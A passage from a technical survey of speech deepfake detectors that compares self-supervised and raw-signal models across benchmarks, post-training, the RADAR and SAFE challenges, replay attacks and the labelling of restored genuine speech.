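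They also found that the detector's scores differed between male and female voices for 15 of the 16 attacks. This can be consistent with the near-zero overlap for gender in Evidence Subspace Projection, because the two studies used different models and a detector's scores can shift with gender even if gender plays almost no part in separating real from fake speech.

A detector can also learn formants explicitly. Negroni, Cuccovillo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Transformer for Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection via Formant Modeling*, trained a network on spectrogram magnitude and phase, with no self-supervised model. The network classifies the recording and, for each frame, predicts the pitch, the first two formants and whether the vocal folds are vibrating. For correctly classified fakes, the frames with the most weight were mainly unvoiced. Unvoiced frames include both consonants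 such as "s" and pauses, so this result does not show whether the network relied on speech or silence, although the team had trimmed the ends of the recordings.

The detector generalized poorly even though it had learned about pitch and formants. Trained on ASVspoof 5, it had an EER of 4.41% on that collection's uncompressed test recordings but between 17% and 21% on three other collections. On average, it did only slightly better than its predecessor, which also predicted formants but in a different way.

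### General properties or dataset cues

The success of these models is usually explained by their capturing general properties of speech. There is good evidence that their features do this, since simple probes can recover pitch and other acoustic properties from them. The claim that the features also capture a general difference between real and synthetic speech is much stronger.

There is some evidence for the stronger claim. Without silence at the ends of the recordings, a simple classifier on frozen WavLM still had an EER of 5.99% on 13 synthesisers, 11 of them new to it. The best frozen XLS-R detectors have an EER of about 5% on In-the-Wild, where silence barely overlaps with the direction that separates real from fake speech. XLS-R also depends on the low frequencies of the voice, as one would expect of a detector that responds to speech. A fine-tuned model moved between ASVspoof 2019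 and ASVspoof 5 has an error of 16% to 18%, which is poor but far from chance, so some of what it learned carries over.

The evidence for dataset-specific cues is more direct because it comes from experiments that changed those cues. Trimming silence multiplied error rates, and fine-tuning on uniform data doubled the overlap with silence. Replacing familiar generators with SoulX-Podcast raised XLS-R's EER from about 4% to 37%.

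Separating the features from the classifier makes the two readings easier to reconcile. Elabid and Arar's four combinations show this most clearly. Two classifiers used the same frozen features and differed only in their training recordings, yet one depended heavily on silence and the other hardly at all. The features capture many differences between real and fake recordings, some general and some accidental, and the labelled data determine which ones a detector uses. Fine-tuning also strengthens the accidental differences inside the network itself.

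For frozen XLS-R on In-the-Wild, silence accounts for 0.3% of the real-fake direction, the contrast between tonal and noisy sounds for 1.6%, and frequency patterns for 5.3% per dimension. Much of the direction may therefore be unrelated to these factors, and it is still unclear how much of the remainder is general. It could reflect traces that many synthesisers share, or unlabelled differences in how people recorded and uploaded the real and fake clips.

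## Accuracy on synthesisers absent from training

If the labelled recordings determine which cues a detector uses, its accuracy on an unfamiliar synthesiser should depend on those recordings as well as on the pre-trained model. Most published comparisons change both at once. A few come closer to changing one at a time, either by training many models on the same small dataset or by training one model on much broader data.

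### Twenty pre-trained models, one training set

In Spoof-SUPERB, Ali and colleagues compared 20 pre-trained models. They froze each model, took a learned weighted sum of its layers, averaged the result over the clip and trained a few small layers on top, using only the ASVspoof 2019 LA training set. Differences in error therefore come from the pre-trained models, though some may be due to chance because each model had only one run.

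XLS-R had the lowest error on average. Its EER was 1.99% on the 2019 evaluation set, 20.07% on In-the-Wild and 45.39% on Deepfake-Eval-2024, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The wav2vec 2.0 models pre-trained on English audiobooks did much worse than XLS-R on In-the-Wild, at 40.95% for the base model and 40.46% for the large one. The large model had about 60 times as much pre-training audio and three times as many parameters, so more speech of the same kind barely helped. XLS-R has the same size and design as the large model but was pre-trained on much more, and more varied, speech. In-the-Wild is in English, so XLS-R's advantage can't come from knowing the test language. It more likely comes from the variety of speakers, rooms and microphones in its pre-training data.

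The training target also seems to matter, about as much as the data. HuBERT Large was trained on the same English audiobooks as wav2vec 2.0 Large and differs from it mainly in what it predicts for each hidden frame. Its EER on In-the-Wild was 21.04%, almost as good as XLS-R's.

The small classifier also limits the results. The four-layer detector of Beheshti and colleagues had an EER of 4.94% on In-the-Wild with the same frozen XLS-R and training data. Even allowing for how they chose the layers, the gap is large enough to show that the 20.07% EER understates what the features contain.

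On part of the 2019 test with background chatter and a long echo added, XLS-R's EER was 9.42%, HuBERT Large's 13.15% and wav2vec 2.0 Large's 30.41%. The EER of wav2vec 2.0 rose about fourfold, from 7.70%, while XLS-R's rose nearly fivefold from a lower starting point. Some models that learn by reconstructing hidden parts of a spectrogram failed altogether, including TERA, whose EER rose from 9.11% to 57.57%.

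No model in the benchmark did well on Deepfake-Eval-2024. The lowest EER was 40.18%, from a spectrogram-based model that had 47.11% on In-the-Wild. Three other models share an EER of 49.800%, and two more share 49.696%. These matches suggest that these five models gave nearly every clip the same score, or that something went wrong in processing. Either way, the ranking of models on this test means little.

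### Post-training

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection*, changed the labelled data instead. Before fine-tuning, they used a post-training step meant to make the model's features useful for telling real from artificial speech in general. They called the resulting models AntiDeepfake.

The pre-trained model processes a clip, one layer averages the model's output over all frames, and a single linear layer turns the average into a score. Training updates every weight, including those of the pre-trained model, with an ordinary classification loss.

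The collection has about 56,000 hours of genuine speech and 18,000 hours of speech with artefacts, in more than 100 languages. Only about a third of the speech with artefacts is text-to-speech or voice conversion. Nearly half is real speech that a vocoder has regenerated, which is easy to make in bulk. The rest is real speech that has passed through a neural codec or a restoration system, which cleans up old or noisy recordings. A single audiobook corpus supplies about 90% of the genuine hours.

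Ge and colleagues treat codec speech as artificial to teach the model fine differences, though they state that it is not deepfake speech. A real caller's voice carries the same traces after passing through a neural codec, so a model used straight after post-training may reject the caller.

The pre-training and post-training data included none of the test sets. Without fine-tuning, the largest model, XLS-R with 2.2 billion parameters, had an EER of 1.23% on In-the-Wild. Even the large wav2vec 2.0 model had an EER of 1.91%, whereas the frozen large model in Spoof-SUPERB was near 40% on the same test, so broad labelled data apparently made up for narrow pre-training.

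In-the-Wild may be comparatively easy for these models because their post-training data includes much similar material, such as the SpoofCeleb fakes and the genuine VoxCeleb2 recordings, both based on clips of celebrities.

Deepfake-Eval-2024 was far harder. The best EER was 25.78%, from the 2.2-billion-parameter XLS-R trained without RawBoost, and the other post-trained models ranged from about 26% to 48%. Ge and colleagues give two reasons, that the fakes are recent and that social media audio has complex backgrounds. They conclude that RawBoost does not imitate such backgrounds well enough and suggest adding background noise and music during training.

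They then fine-tuned some of the models on the training part of Deepfake-Eval-2024 and scored its test recordings in segments of fixed length. With four-second segments, the billion-parameter XLS-R had an EER of 11.85% with post-training and 19.95% without it. With 50-second segments, the EERs were 8.29% and 11.21%. Longer segments help partly because a short one may contain mostly silence. For the largest XLS-R, post-training made little difference at four seconds, with EERs of 12.14% against 12.88%.

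AASIST, which has 0.3 million parameters and no pre-training, did surprisingly well in this comparison. After training on ASVspoof 2019 and fine-tuning on Deepfake-Eval-2024, it had an EER of 16.99% with four-second segments, lower than four of the five self-supervised models without post-training and two of the five with it. A small network can therefore compete once it has been fine-tuned on recordings from the same source as the test data. These fine-tuned figures do not measure performance on unseen synthesisers, because the training and test parts come from one collection gathered in the same year.

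### The detectors side by side

Raw-signal networks trained only on ASVspoof 2019 are near chance on In-the-Wild. Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Speech DF Arena*, ran the released versions of a dozen public detectors on 14 test sets. RawNet2's EER rose from 4.59% on the 2019 test to 49.00% on In-the-Wild, and AASIST's rose from 0.82% to 43.00%. The EER of XLS-R with an AASIST back end, fine-tuned on the same data, rose from 0.22% to 11.19%.

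Averaged over all 14 test sets, the XLS-R detector had an EER of 18.02%, about half of AASIST's 34.49%, but its advantage was uneven. Its EER was 43.36% on CodecFake, whose fakes come from neural codecs, and 46.12% on SONAR, a collection of speech from recent text-to-speech systems.

Training a raw-signal network on broad data can show how much of this gap is due to the architecture. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained AASIST this way in *Teffic-Audio*, while building their own detector. Their training data combined 14 collections of fake speech with five of real speech, and each training round drew equally from every synthesiser and every real source. They also distorted half of the clips with noise, echo, compression, filtering or lost packets. The resulting network had an EER of 2.23% on In-the-Wild, compared with 43.01% for the version trained on ASVspoof 2019.

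The table brings these figures together. A dash means that the source gives no figure.

| Detector | Front end | Labelled training data | ASVspoof 2019 LA | In-the-Wild | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | Sinc filters | ASVspoof 2019 LA | 4.59% | 49.19% | 48.20% | Dowerah and colleagues; Ge and colleagues |
| AASIST | Sinc filters | ASVspoof 2019 LA | 0.82% | 43.01% | 55.22% | Dowerah and colleagues; Ge and colleagues |
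| Small classifier | wav2vec 2.0 Large, frozen | ASVspoof 2019 LA | 7.70% | 40.46% | 55.76% | Ali and colleagues |
| Small classifier | XLS-R, frozen | ASVspoof 2019 LA | 1.99% | 20.07% | 45.39% | Ali and colleagues |
| AASIST back end | XLS-R, fine-tuned | ASVspoof 2019 LA | 0.22% | 11.19% | – | Dowerah and colleagues |
| AASIST | Sinc filters | 19 collections | 16.23% | 2.23% | – | Lin and colleagues |
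| Attention pooling | XLS-R, fine-tuned | 19 collections | 2.29% | 2.07% | – | Lin and colleagues |
| Linear layer | wav2vec 2.0 Large, post-trained | 74,000 hours | – | 1.91% | 33.38% | Ge and colleagues |
| Linear layer | XLS-R (2.2 billion), post-trained | 74,000 hours | – | 1.23% | 27.77% | Ge and colleagues |
| AASIST | Sinc filters | ASVspoof 2019 LA, then Deepfake-Eval-2024 | – | – | 16.99% | Ge and colleagues |
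| Linear layer | XLS-R (1 billion), post-trained | 74,000 hours, then Deepfake-Eval-2024 | – | – | 11.85% | Ge and colleagues |

Front ends can be compared fairly only between rows with the same training data. Summaries of this field tend to compare RawNet2's 49.19% with the post-trained XLS-R's 1.23%, which wrongly attributes the effect of 74,000 hours of labelled speech to the pre-trained model. On In-the-Wild, XLS-R is clearly better than sinc filters when the detectors are trained on ASVspoof 2019, but the two are almost level when trained on the 19 collections.

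The retrained AASIST and XLS-R differ more clearly on other tests than on In-the-Wild. Lin and colleagues also report a pooled EER, which uses a single threshold for all 14 test sets and so penalises a detector whose scores shift between them. It was 15.67% for the retrained AASIST and 6.08% for XLS-R. After retraining, AASIST's EER on its original test also rose from 0.82% to 16.23%. A network that small may be unable to fit so many kinds of speech at once, and pre-training probably still helps most with this.

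Lin and colleagues' training data include the official training parts of several of the 14 test collections, although not of In-the-Wild or SONAR. The RawNet2 results that Ge and colleagues quote match a public leaderboard entry in which RawNet2 had an EER of 33.04% even on ASVspoof 2019, which suggests faulty weights or settings. RawNet2's result on In-the-Wild is about 49% in both versions, so the conclusion for that test still holds.

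### Tests on recent synthesisers

In-the-Wild dates from 2022, and most of the collections above contain systems that are several years old. Tests published in 2026 use newer systems, and their results are less consistent.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, trained XLS-R with AASIST on Mandarin speech from three voice-cloning systems. The detector's EER was 0.83% on new speakers with the same three systems, and 24.84% on speech from eight other text-to-speech systems. The second test has only 326 clips, 157 of them real, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 18% and 32%. The same detector had EERs of 3.48% and 4.59% on the two ASVspoof 2021 tasks, which are in English and use older synthesisers. In this case, the newer systems raised the error much more than the change of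 language did.

Hong and colleagues believe the detectors fail because the newest synthesisers produce natural prosody, breathing and coherent phase, and lack the vocoder faults the detectors were trained on. This remains a hypothesis, based on listening to and inspecting the misclassified clips.

Sharma and Wang (2026), in *VoxENES 2026*, tested eight released detectors on English and Spanish speech from ten synthesisers, eight of them from 2025. The lowest overall EER, 28.98%, came from a spectrogram Transformer trained on ASVspoof 5. A detector combining wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST had an EER of 39.16%, and RawNet2 had 47.03%. The detectors were trained on different data, so this ranking does not show that spectrograms are the better input.

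The overall figures also include results on fakes that Sharma and Wang had compressed, mixed with noise or otherwise processed. They did not process the real recordings, so a detector can identify a fake from the processing alone. With loud white noise on the fakes, RawNet2's EER fell from 51.3% to 27.9%. The EERs on unprocessed fakes are more reliable, at 26.7% for the spectrogram Transformer, 41.0% for wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST and 51.3% for RawNet2. The hardest synthesiser to detect was Seed-VC, a voice conversion system on which no detector had an EER below 41%.

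Singh and colleagues generated 4,000 clips with each of three synthesisers. XLS-R combined with SLS had an EER of 7.07% on Dia2, which produces dialogue as a continuous stream, 17.60% on Maya1 and 27.10% on MeloTTS. XLS-R with AASIST had EERs of 9.18%, 19.57% and 23.25% on the same three. A third detector, built on the speech recognition model Whisper, had the lowest EER of the three detectors on MeloTTS (17.05%) and the highest on Maya1 (35.95%).

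The XLS-R detectors did worst on MeloTTS, although it has the most conventional design of the three, a compact network of a type that predates systems built on language models. This is evidence against a simple link between how new a synthesiser's design is and how hard its speech is to detect. The results also contradict the expectation of Singh and colleagues that MeloTTS's overly regular phase would give waveform detectors a strong signal. Either the signal is weaker than they thought, or detectors trained on other synthesisers had not learned to use it.

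The largest recent comparison comes from Podonos, a company that also ranks text-to-speech systems. Its test has 4,524 English clips with private labels, half of them real and half from about 25 current synthesisers. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) describe the October 2026 results in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. Thirteen of 28 systems were at least 95% accurate, and the two best, both from the three researchers' own company, made three errors each. The public academic detectors performed about as well as guessing, with RawNet2 50.66% accurate and AASIST 48.17%. Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* reports that none of nine downloadable models was more than 63% accurate on an earlier release.

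The post-trained XLS-R had an accuracy of 70.47%, better than most of the public detectors, but it missed 58.6% of the fakes. These figures are not comparable with an EER, because Podonos scores each system at its default threshold. The model flagged only 0.4% of real clips, so a different threshold would have caught more fakes but also raised more false alarms. The published rates are not enough to work out how many more fakes it would have caught.

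All the real speech in the Podonos test comes from VCTK, LJ Speech and LibriTTS, three public corpora that developers have used for years. The AntiDeepfake training data include speech from all three. Low false-alarm rates are therefore easier to achieve on these clips than on a phone call from an unfamiliar speaker. The test is informative mainly about fakes, and the best commercial results on those show that current synthesisers still leave traces that a detector can learn.

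### Where the evidence arises

Newer systems could be harder to detect because their vocoders are better, their acoustic models are better, or the detectors were trained on neither. In *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*, Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated the acoustic model from the vocoder in F5-TTS, a recent text-to-speech system that passes its spectrograms to the BigVGAN vocoder.

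One experiment used the same vocoder, BigVGAN, to make two kinds of artificial speech. For the first, BigVGAN converted the spectrogram of a real recording back into sound. For the second, it converted a spectrogram that F5-TTS had generated from text. A detector that can pick out the first kind must be using traces of the vocoder. Any further drop in error on the second kind comes from the acoustic model, F5-TTS.

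The detectors tested were trained only on ASVspoof 2019 and included XLS-R with SLS and a version of AASIST with sinc filters. The real speech came from LibriSpeech, an audiobook corpus, or from VCTK.

| Artificial speech | XLS-R, LibriSpeech | XLS-R, VCTK | AASIST, LibriSpeech | AASIST, VCTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real spectrogram, BigVGAN | 38.00% | 45.94% | 50.63% | 51.33% |
| F5-TTS spectrogram, BigVGAN | 15.46% | 3.45% | 28.75% | 28.95% |
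| F5-TTS after an update to its acoustic model | 19.42% | 4.09% | 47.67% | 31.71% |

The detectors stayed close to chance on real speech regenerated with BigVGAN, and they separated real from synthetic speech mainly when the acoustic model generated the spectrogram. This result depends on the vocoder. When Shin and colleagues regenerated real speech with Vocos instead, XLS-R's EER was 12.00% on LibriSpeech and 22.01% on VCTK. The comparison also cannot separate the acoustic model's faults from ordinary differences in phrasing, since the generated speech has its own rhythm and intonation.

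Ge and colleagues wondered whether vocoded real speech, which is much easier to produce, might be enough for post-training. The experiment suggests that speech vocoded with a model as good as BigVGAN would lack most of the evidence of synthesis.

The same fakes were much easier to detect when tested against some sources of real speech than others. For the original F5-TTS, XLS-R's EER was 3.45% with VCTK, which supplied the real speech in the detector's training data, 15.46% with LibriSpeech, and 35.33% with recordings of parliamentary speech. The synthesiser was equally new to the detector in all three cases, so a high error on an unseen synthesiser can come largely from unfamiliar real speech, including the voices that the synthesiser imitates.

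Shin and colleagues then updated the acoustic model without using any of the detectors. Measures of quality and intelligibility hardly changed, but every detector's error rose on both corpora, by anywhere from less than one point to 19 points.

To find out whether the update had removed the traces of synthesis or only changed them, they trained XLS-R further on about 2,580 real VCTK utterances and matching fakes from the updated system. Its EER on the updated system's fakes of LibriSpeech speakers fell from 19.42% to 7.46%. On the original system's fakes, which the extra training had not included, it fell from 15.46% to 5.92%. The updated system's fakes therefore still contained traces of synthesis, which the detector could learn to find from examples.

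The extra training slightly worsened performance elsewhere, raising the EER on In-the-Wild from 7.46% to 9.53%. When the additional recordings came from LibriSpeech instead, the detector did better on the F5-TTS fakes, but its EER on ASVspoof 2021 LA rose from 2.87% to 8.35%. A team that keeps updating a detector for new synthesisers would need to retain older material in the training data.

### Can training data keep up?

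Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, argue that it cannot. Recordings vary by device, surroundings, codec, platform processing, speaking style, language, accent and synthesiser. If a detector needs n examples of every combination, the number required is

n × |D| × |E| × |C| × |P| × |S| × |L| × |A| × |T|

where each letter stands for one of these eight factors and the bars for the number of its settings. With only five settings per factor there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, and a single new family of synthesisers adds another 78,125. Data collection adds recordings one condition at a time, so the uncovered part keeps growing. Berisha and colleagues call this gap "coverage debt". Attackers can look for the uncovered combinations, which makes the worst case more important than the average.

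They also argue that as synthesis improves, real and fake speech may overlap so much that some errors become unavoidable regardless of the training data.

Regrouped results from earlier tests of an XLS-R detector cover more than 160 sets of fakes paired with nine sets of real speech. Error was low for fakes from 2019 and 2021, modest for 2022 and much higher for 2024. Meetings, interviews and social media clips were the hardest real speech, and read speech was the easiest.

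The rise in error by year is limited evidence that newer fakes are harder to detect, because the source of the fakes changes along with their age. The older fakes come largely from ASVspoof, while the recent ones include neural codec output and LlamaPartialSpoof, whose recordings are only partly fake. A detector that scores whole clips would struggle with partly fake recordings from any year. Still, the results of Hong and colleagues support the same conclusion, as does the 37% error of XLS-R on an unseen podcast-style generator.

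Multiplying also assumes that a detector must see each combination in training, and some evidence contradicts this. The detector that Hong and colleagues trained on Mandarin worked on English fakes without English training examples. Developers can also create combinations artificially. Software that imitates nine codecs can apply each of them to every recording from every synthesiser, which multiplies the coverage with very little extra effort.

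Lin and colleagues measured how much this helps. Their detector had a pooled EER of 7.16% when trained on the 14 collections of fakes merged together. Drawing equally from every synthesiser and source lowered it to 6.46%, and extra real speech lowered it to 5.44%. Adding RawBoost raised it to 5.90%, but the full set of distortions lowered it to 1.45%. On ASVspoof 5, moving from RawBoost to the full set cut the EER from 17.81% to 1.41%. Part of that gain may be specific to this test, because its organisers passed some real speech through the Encodec codec. The distortions include Encodec, while the merged training data label other codec speech as fake.

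The claim that broader training data closes the gap is therefore well supported, though much of the improvement came from covering more recording conditions rather than adding synthesisers. The full detector's EER was 0.25% on SONAR, none of which was in the training data.

Dhondiyal, Sharma and Vishwakarma (2026) argue in *FlowFake* that detectors fail on new data because their architecture summarises frames and discards how the features move over time. Their small spectrogram network models that movement. When trained on FakeOrReal, it was 70.91% accurate on In-the-Wild, against 57.8% for a wav2vec 2.0 detector. When trained on ASVspoof 2019 instead, it was 61.71% accurate, against 79.7% for the wav2vec 2.0 detector. Changing the training set thus raised the wav2vec 2.0 detector's accuracy by 22 points, which is hard to reconcile with a mainly architectural failure. The standard deviation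 of its accuracy between runs also reached 17.5 points in one setting, so small differences in such comparisons are not meaningful.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, provide the most direct test of how much changing the training data can help. They collected clips of 180 public figures in 14 languages from seven social media platforms, then trained the same XLS-R and AASIST detector on eight datasets in turn.

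| Training data | ASVspoof 2019 LA | In-the-Wild | ML-ITW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 LA | 0.15% | 7.25% | 49.40% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 16.91% | 14.39% | 42.89% |
| Codecfake | 1.99% | 5.06% | 35.89% |
| FSW (Chinese social media) | 49.45% | 47.98% | 36.79% |
| SpeechFake | 10.55% | 2.62% | 32.92% |
| SpoofCeleb | 20.79% | 3.59% | 27.65% |

The table omits two datasets, CD-ADD and DFADD, which gave results between these extremes. Better training data cut the error on In-the-Wild by almost two thirds, but the error on the new clips was at least 27% with every dataset. After training on ASVspoof 2019, the pre-trained XLS-R with AASIST did no better on the new clips than the original AASIST with sinc filters, which had an EER of 41.85%.

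Each of these detectors was trained on a single dataset, so training on a mixture of datasets, as Lin and colleagues did, might work better. The post-trained models are the closest comparison, and they also had errors of about 26% or more on Deepfake-Eval-2024. Both tests contain multilingual social media audio with unknown synthesisers, so the remaining errors could come from the fakes, the background noise, the platforms' processing or wrong labels. Li and colleagues labelled some clips as fake because the words did not fit the speaker's known views, although they checked these clips against reliable sources and left out doubtful cases.

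Results so far give little support for an unavoidable error floor. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, fine-tuning and longer segments reduced the best error from about 26% to 8%, and the best commercial systems make very few errors on clean speech from current synthesisers. The results do support the view that detectors lag behind new synthesisers. Hong and colleagues estimate that new synthesis designs appear every month, while detectors take months or years to retrain. Retraining can be quick, since Shin and colleagues needed only 2,000 training steps on one graphics processor. Obtaining samples is harder, because an attacker who uses a private or newly modified system need not publish any.

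## Compression, noise and other changes to the recording

Anyone can compress a recording, add noise to it or play it through a loudspeaker, and such changes can remove the evidence a detector needs. Resampling a 16 kHz recording to 8 kHz deletes the upper half of its frequency range, everything above 4 kHz, including any traces of synthesis there. Luong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RADAR Challenge 2026* that reverberation and background sound can blur or cover what remains. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites work in which self-supervised detectors performed fairly well under moderate compression but noticeably worse on low-bitrate MP3 files.

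Processing also leaves traces of its own. Those of a neural codec, for example, can lead a detector to reject a genuine call.

Processing changes both real and fake recordings, while a new synthesiser changes only the fakes. A new synthesiser may leave unfamiliar traces, which a detector can learn from examples, but no training can recover a trace that a codec has deleted. However, developers can imitate many kinds of processing without samples from an attacker. RawBoost did this for telephone lines, and training on perturbed phase helped AASIST with some codecs.

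### RADAR 2026

Luong and colleagues ran the RADAR challenge in spring 2026 to test detectors on speech that has been through ordinary media processing. The evaluation set has 50,000 genuine and 52,726 synthetic recordings in English, Singapore English, Mandarin, Taiwanese Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese. The synthetic recordings come from ten text-to-speech systems, five of them commercial.

The organisers put every recording, real or fake, through the same chain of random changes. They compressed half with Opus, MP3 or AAC. Smaller shares received background music, sound effects, room echo, a telephone-like frequency limit or simulated dropouts. The organisers trimmed silence from three quarters of the recordings, so detectors can rely less on silence to tell real from fake. By the published probabilities, each one went through about four steps on average, including a volume adjustment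 applied to every recording.

The baseline was the public wav2vec 2.0 detector with an AASIST back end, trained on ASVspoof 2019 with RawBoost. Its EER was 42.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best team had an EER of 5.10%, and the next three had 5.67%, 8.04% and 9.05%.

It is not yet known why the best systems did well. The organisers allowed any public training data outside a short list of exclusions and, according to the RADAR Challenge's website, *Robust Audio Deepfake Recognition under Media Transformations* (2026), pre-trained models such as WavLM and XLS-R. But Luong and colleagues had no descriptions of the top systems to publish, so the results do not show which front ends those systems used.

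The test also changes the synthesisers, languages and processing at once, and there are no scores for the same recordings before processing, so the baseline's 42.6% can't be attributed to processing alone. The best detectors handled all of these changes together with an error near 5%. Half of the genuine speech comes from Common Voice, a public corpus that many teams may have trained on, so some of it may have been familiar to their detectors.

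Teams' rankings changed a lot between the English development set and the evaluation set. The team with the lowest development error, 1.27%, came second in the evaluation, and the team that finished third had ranked tenth on the development set, with an error of 16.03%.

### SAFE

The SAFE challenge isolates the effect of processing better, because all three of its tasks used fakes from the same 13 text-to-speech systems. In *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*, Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues (2025) tested detectors first on unmodified fakes, then on fakes with 18 kinds of processing, and finally on fakes "laundered" with car noise, echo or re-recording to evade detection. Teams submitted code and never had access to the recordings.

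The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine recordings accepted. Guessing scores 50%.

| Team | Front end | Unmodified | Processed | Laundered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politecnico di Milano | Three spectrogram networks | 87% | 80% | 66% |
| Purdue | Not reported | 77% | 67% | 55% |
| Michigan | Self-supervised, AASIST back end | 75% | 77% | 61% |
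| Chinese Academy of Sciences | AASIST | 74% | 78% | 57% |
| JAIST (Japan) | RawNet2, AASIST and self-supervised features | 68% | 72% | 66% |
| Hangzhou Dianzi | RawNet2 with self-supervised initialisation | 67% | 58% | 51% |

The winning system used spectrograms rather than the raw waveform or a self-supervised model. It was also trained on the most datasets, so its success may be due more to data than to spectrograms. It detected 79% of the unmodified fakes, 67% of the processed ones and 39% of the laundered ones, while accepting 92% to 95% of the genuine speech.

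The Milan team's balanced accuracy fell to 67% on fakes compressed three times in a row, 69% on those compressed with Opus and 70% on those with added noise, but it rose to 92% and 95% on fakes that had passed through the neural codecs Encodec and FocalCodec. Trapeznikov and colleagues attribute the rise to the codecs' similarity to the decoders in synthesisers.

These scores probably understate the harm from processing, because the organisers processed only the fakes. A detector that treats codec traces as a sign of fakery gains accuracy on this test, but it would also raise false alarms on genuine speech sent through the same codecs, and SAFE does not measure those false alarms.

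The teams also got feedback during the first round, when twelve of them made more than 700 submissions and saw their accuracy on part of the test. On unmodified audio, the Milan team's score rose from 52% on its first submission to 87% on its last, and no team's first submission scored above 65%. A company that installs a detector on its phone lines usually gets no such feedback, so the first scores may better predict how these systems would perform there.

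In *Multilingual Dataset Integration Strategies for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Ali, Subramani and colleagues, 2025), the Michigan team lengthened the clips from 4 to 12 seconds while keeping the same training data and a WavLM front end. Accuracy rose from 58.7% to 76.5% on processed audio, but only from 74.5% to 76.6% on unmodified audio. Longer clips may give the detector more chances to find a trace of synthesis that survived the processing. On laundered audio, no version with WavLM scored above 51.8%, even after the team broadened the training data. MAE-AST, a self-supervised model that takes spectrograms as input, reached 62.3%, though it was much worse on the other two kinds of audio.

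### Playing a fake through a loudspeaker

Re-recording is the simplest of these attacks and one of the most effective. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) re-recorded genuine and synthetic speech in six languages with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. They then ran six public detectors on the original files and the re-recordings.

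| Detector | EER, original files | EER, re-recorded |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST | 10.6% | 24.8% |
| XLS-R with a Conformer | 13.3% | 37.3% |
| RawGAT-ST | 19.8% | 40.2% |
| RawNet2 | 25.9% | 43.1% |
| Raw PC-DARTS | 32.1% | 43.9% |
| Whisper-based detector | 44.7% | 49.5% |

Re-recording caused errors almost entirely by making fakes pass as real, at least for one detector. Müller and colleagues retrained wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST on a cleaner dataset and found that it accepted 98.3% of the original genuine recordings and 97.7% of the re-recorded ones. Its accuracy on fakes from one synthesiser, XTTS v2, fell from 100% to 59.4% after re-recording.

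Adding noise to the original files changed the detector's accuracy on each synthesiser by about three points at most. The speech was between 32 and 10,000 times as powerful as the noise, the same range as in SAFE, where noise made detection much worse. Detectors evidently differ in their sensitivity to noise, but noise does not explain the replay result, which is more likely caused by filtering from the loudspeaker, room and microphone. *ReplayFactor* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows two loudspeakers weakening the frequencies above 4 kHz in different ways.

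Retraining only partly restores the detector's accuracy on re-recorded speech. Its EER rose from 4.7% on the original files to 18.2% on the re-recordings, then fell to 11.0% on the re-recordings when Müller and colleagues added the echo patterns of their recording setups to the training data. Those patterns came from the same rooms and equipment as the test, so a defender who doesn't know the attacker's equipment would probably do worse.

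Training on actual re-recordings helps more. In *EchoFake* (Zhang, Huang and Ren, 2025), three detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 had EERs of 43% to 46% on a test with new speakers, synthesisers, rooms and devices. When they were trained on EchoFake's replayed speech, their EERs were between 12% and 21%. He et al. reached 3.05% on the same test by combining a post-trained self-supervised model with hand-designed spectral features that had worked well against older replay attacks. Without those features the EER was 8.11%, so the self-supervised model had apparently missed some evidence of replay.

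He and colleagues also recorded about 185,000 replayed Chinese fakes from 22 synthesisers on 90 pairs of devices. Their detector correctly labelled 97% of replayed fakes from unfamiliar synthesisers, but only 83% of those recorded with unfamiliar devices and 74% when both were unfamiliar. In this collection, unfamiliar devices were therefore harder for the detector than unfamiliar synthesisers. A public post-trained detector that had not been trained on replayed fakes caught only 55%.

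The EERs in these studies measure different things, because Müller and colleagues count a re-recording of a real person as genuine, while EchoFake counts it as spoofed. A detector could therefore do well on EchoFake partly by recognising loudspeakers. Treating re-recordings as spoofed is reasonable for a bank that uses voices as passwords, since a thief can replay a stolen recording of the customer, but it would be wrong for a journalist checking a speech that someone filmed from a television.

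### Genuine speech that software has altered

The same ambiguity affects people who clean up their own recordings. In *What Counts as Real?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026) applied two changes to genuine and synthetic speech, both of which keep the speaker and the words. Speech restoration, done here with a model called Sidon, turns a poor recording into a clean one. Voice quality conversion makes a voice breathier or creakier.

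The last layers of a public detector built on the billion-parameter XLS-R were fine-tuned on data that included converted speech but no restored speech. The detector then recognised only 11.8% of restored genuine recordings as genuine, so what it learned from converted speech did not carry over to restored speech. After restored speech was added to the training data, it recognised 88.1%.

Whether it is an error to flag such a recording depends on what "fake" means. Sidon generates new audio from the features of a speech model, so the detector is right if "fake" means that a machine produced the waveform, but wrong if it means that the person never said those words. Researchers label such speech differently. RADAR and ASVspoof 5 keep the genuine label on processed human speech, although Luong and colleagues concede that heavy processing can leave traces resembling synthesis. Ge and colleagues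 counted restored human speech as artificial when they post-trained their models.

For a caller or a witness, the question is usually who spoke, so flagging restored speech is a false alarm. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues argue that a single label cannot show both whether a recording was processed and whether its source was human. They trained the detector to choose among four labels: genuine, fake, processed genuine and processed fake. On ASVspoof 5 speech, its EER was 0.14% for whether a recording had been converted and 11.06% for whether the source was human.

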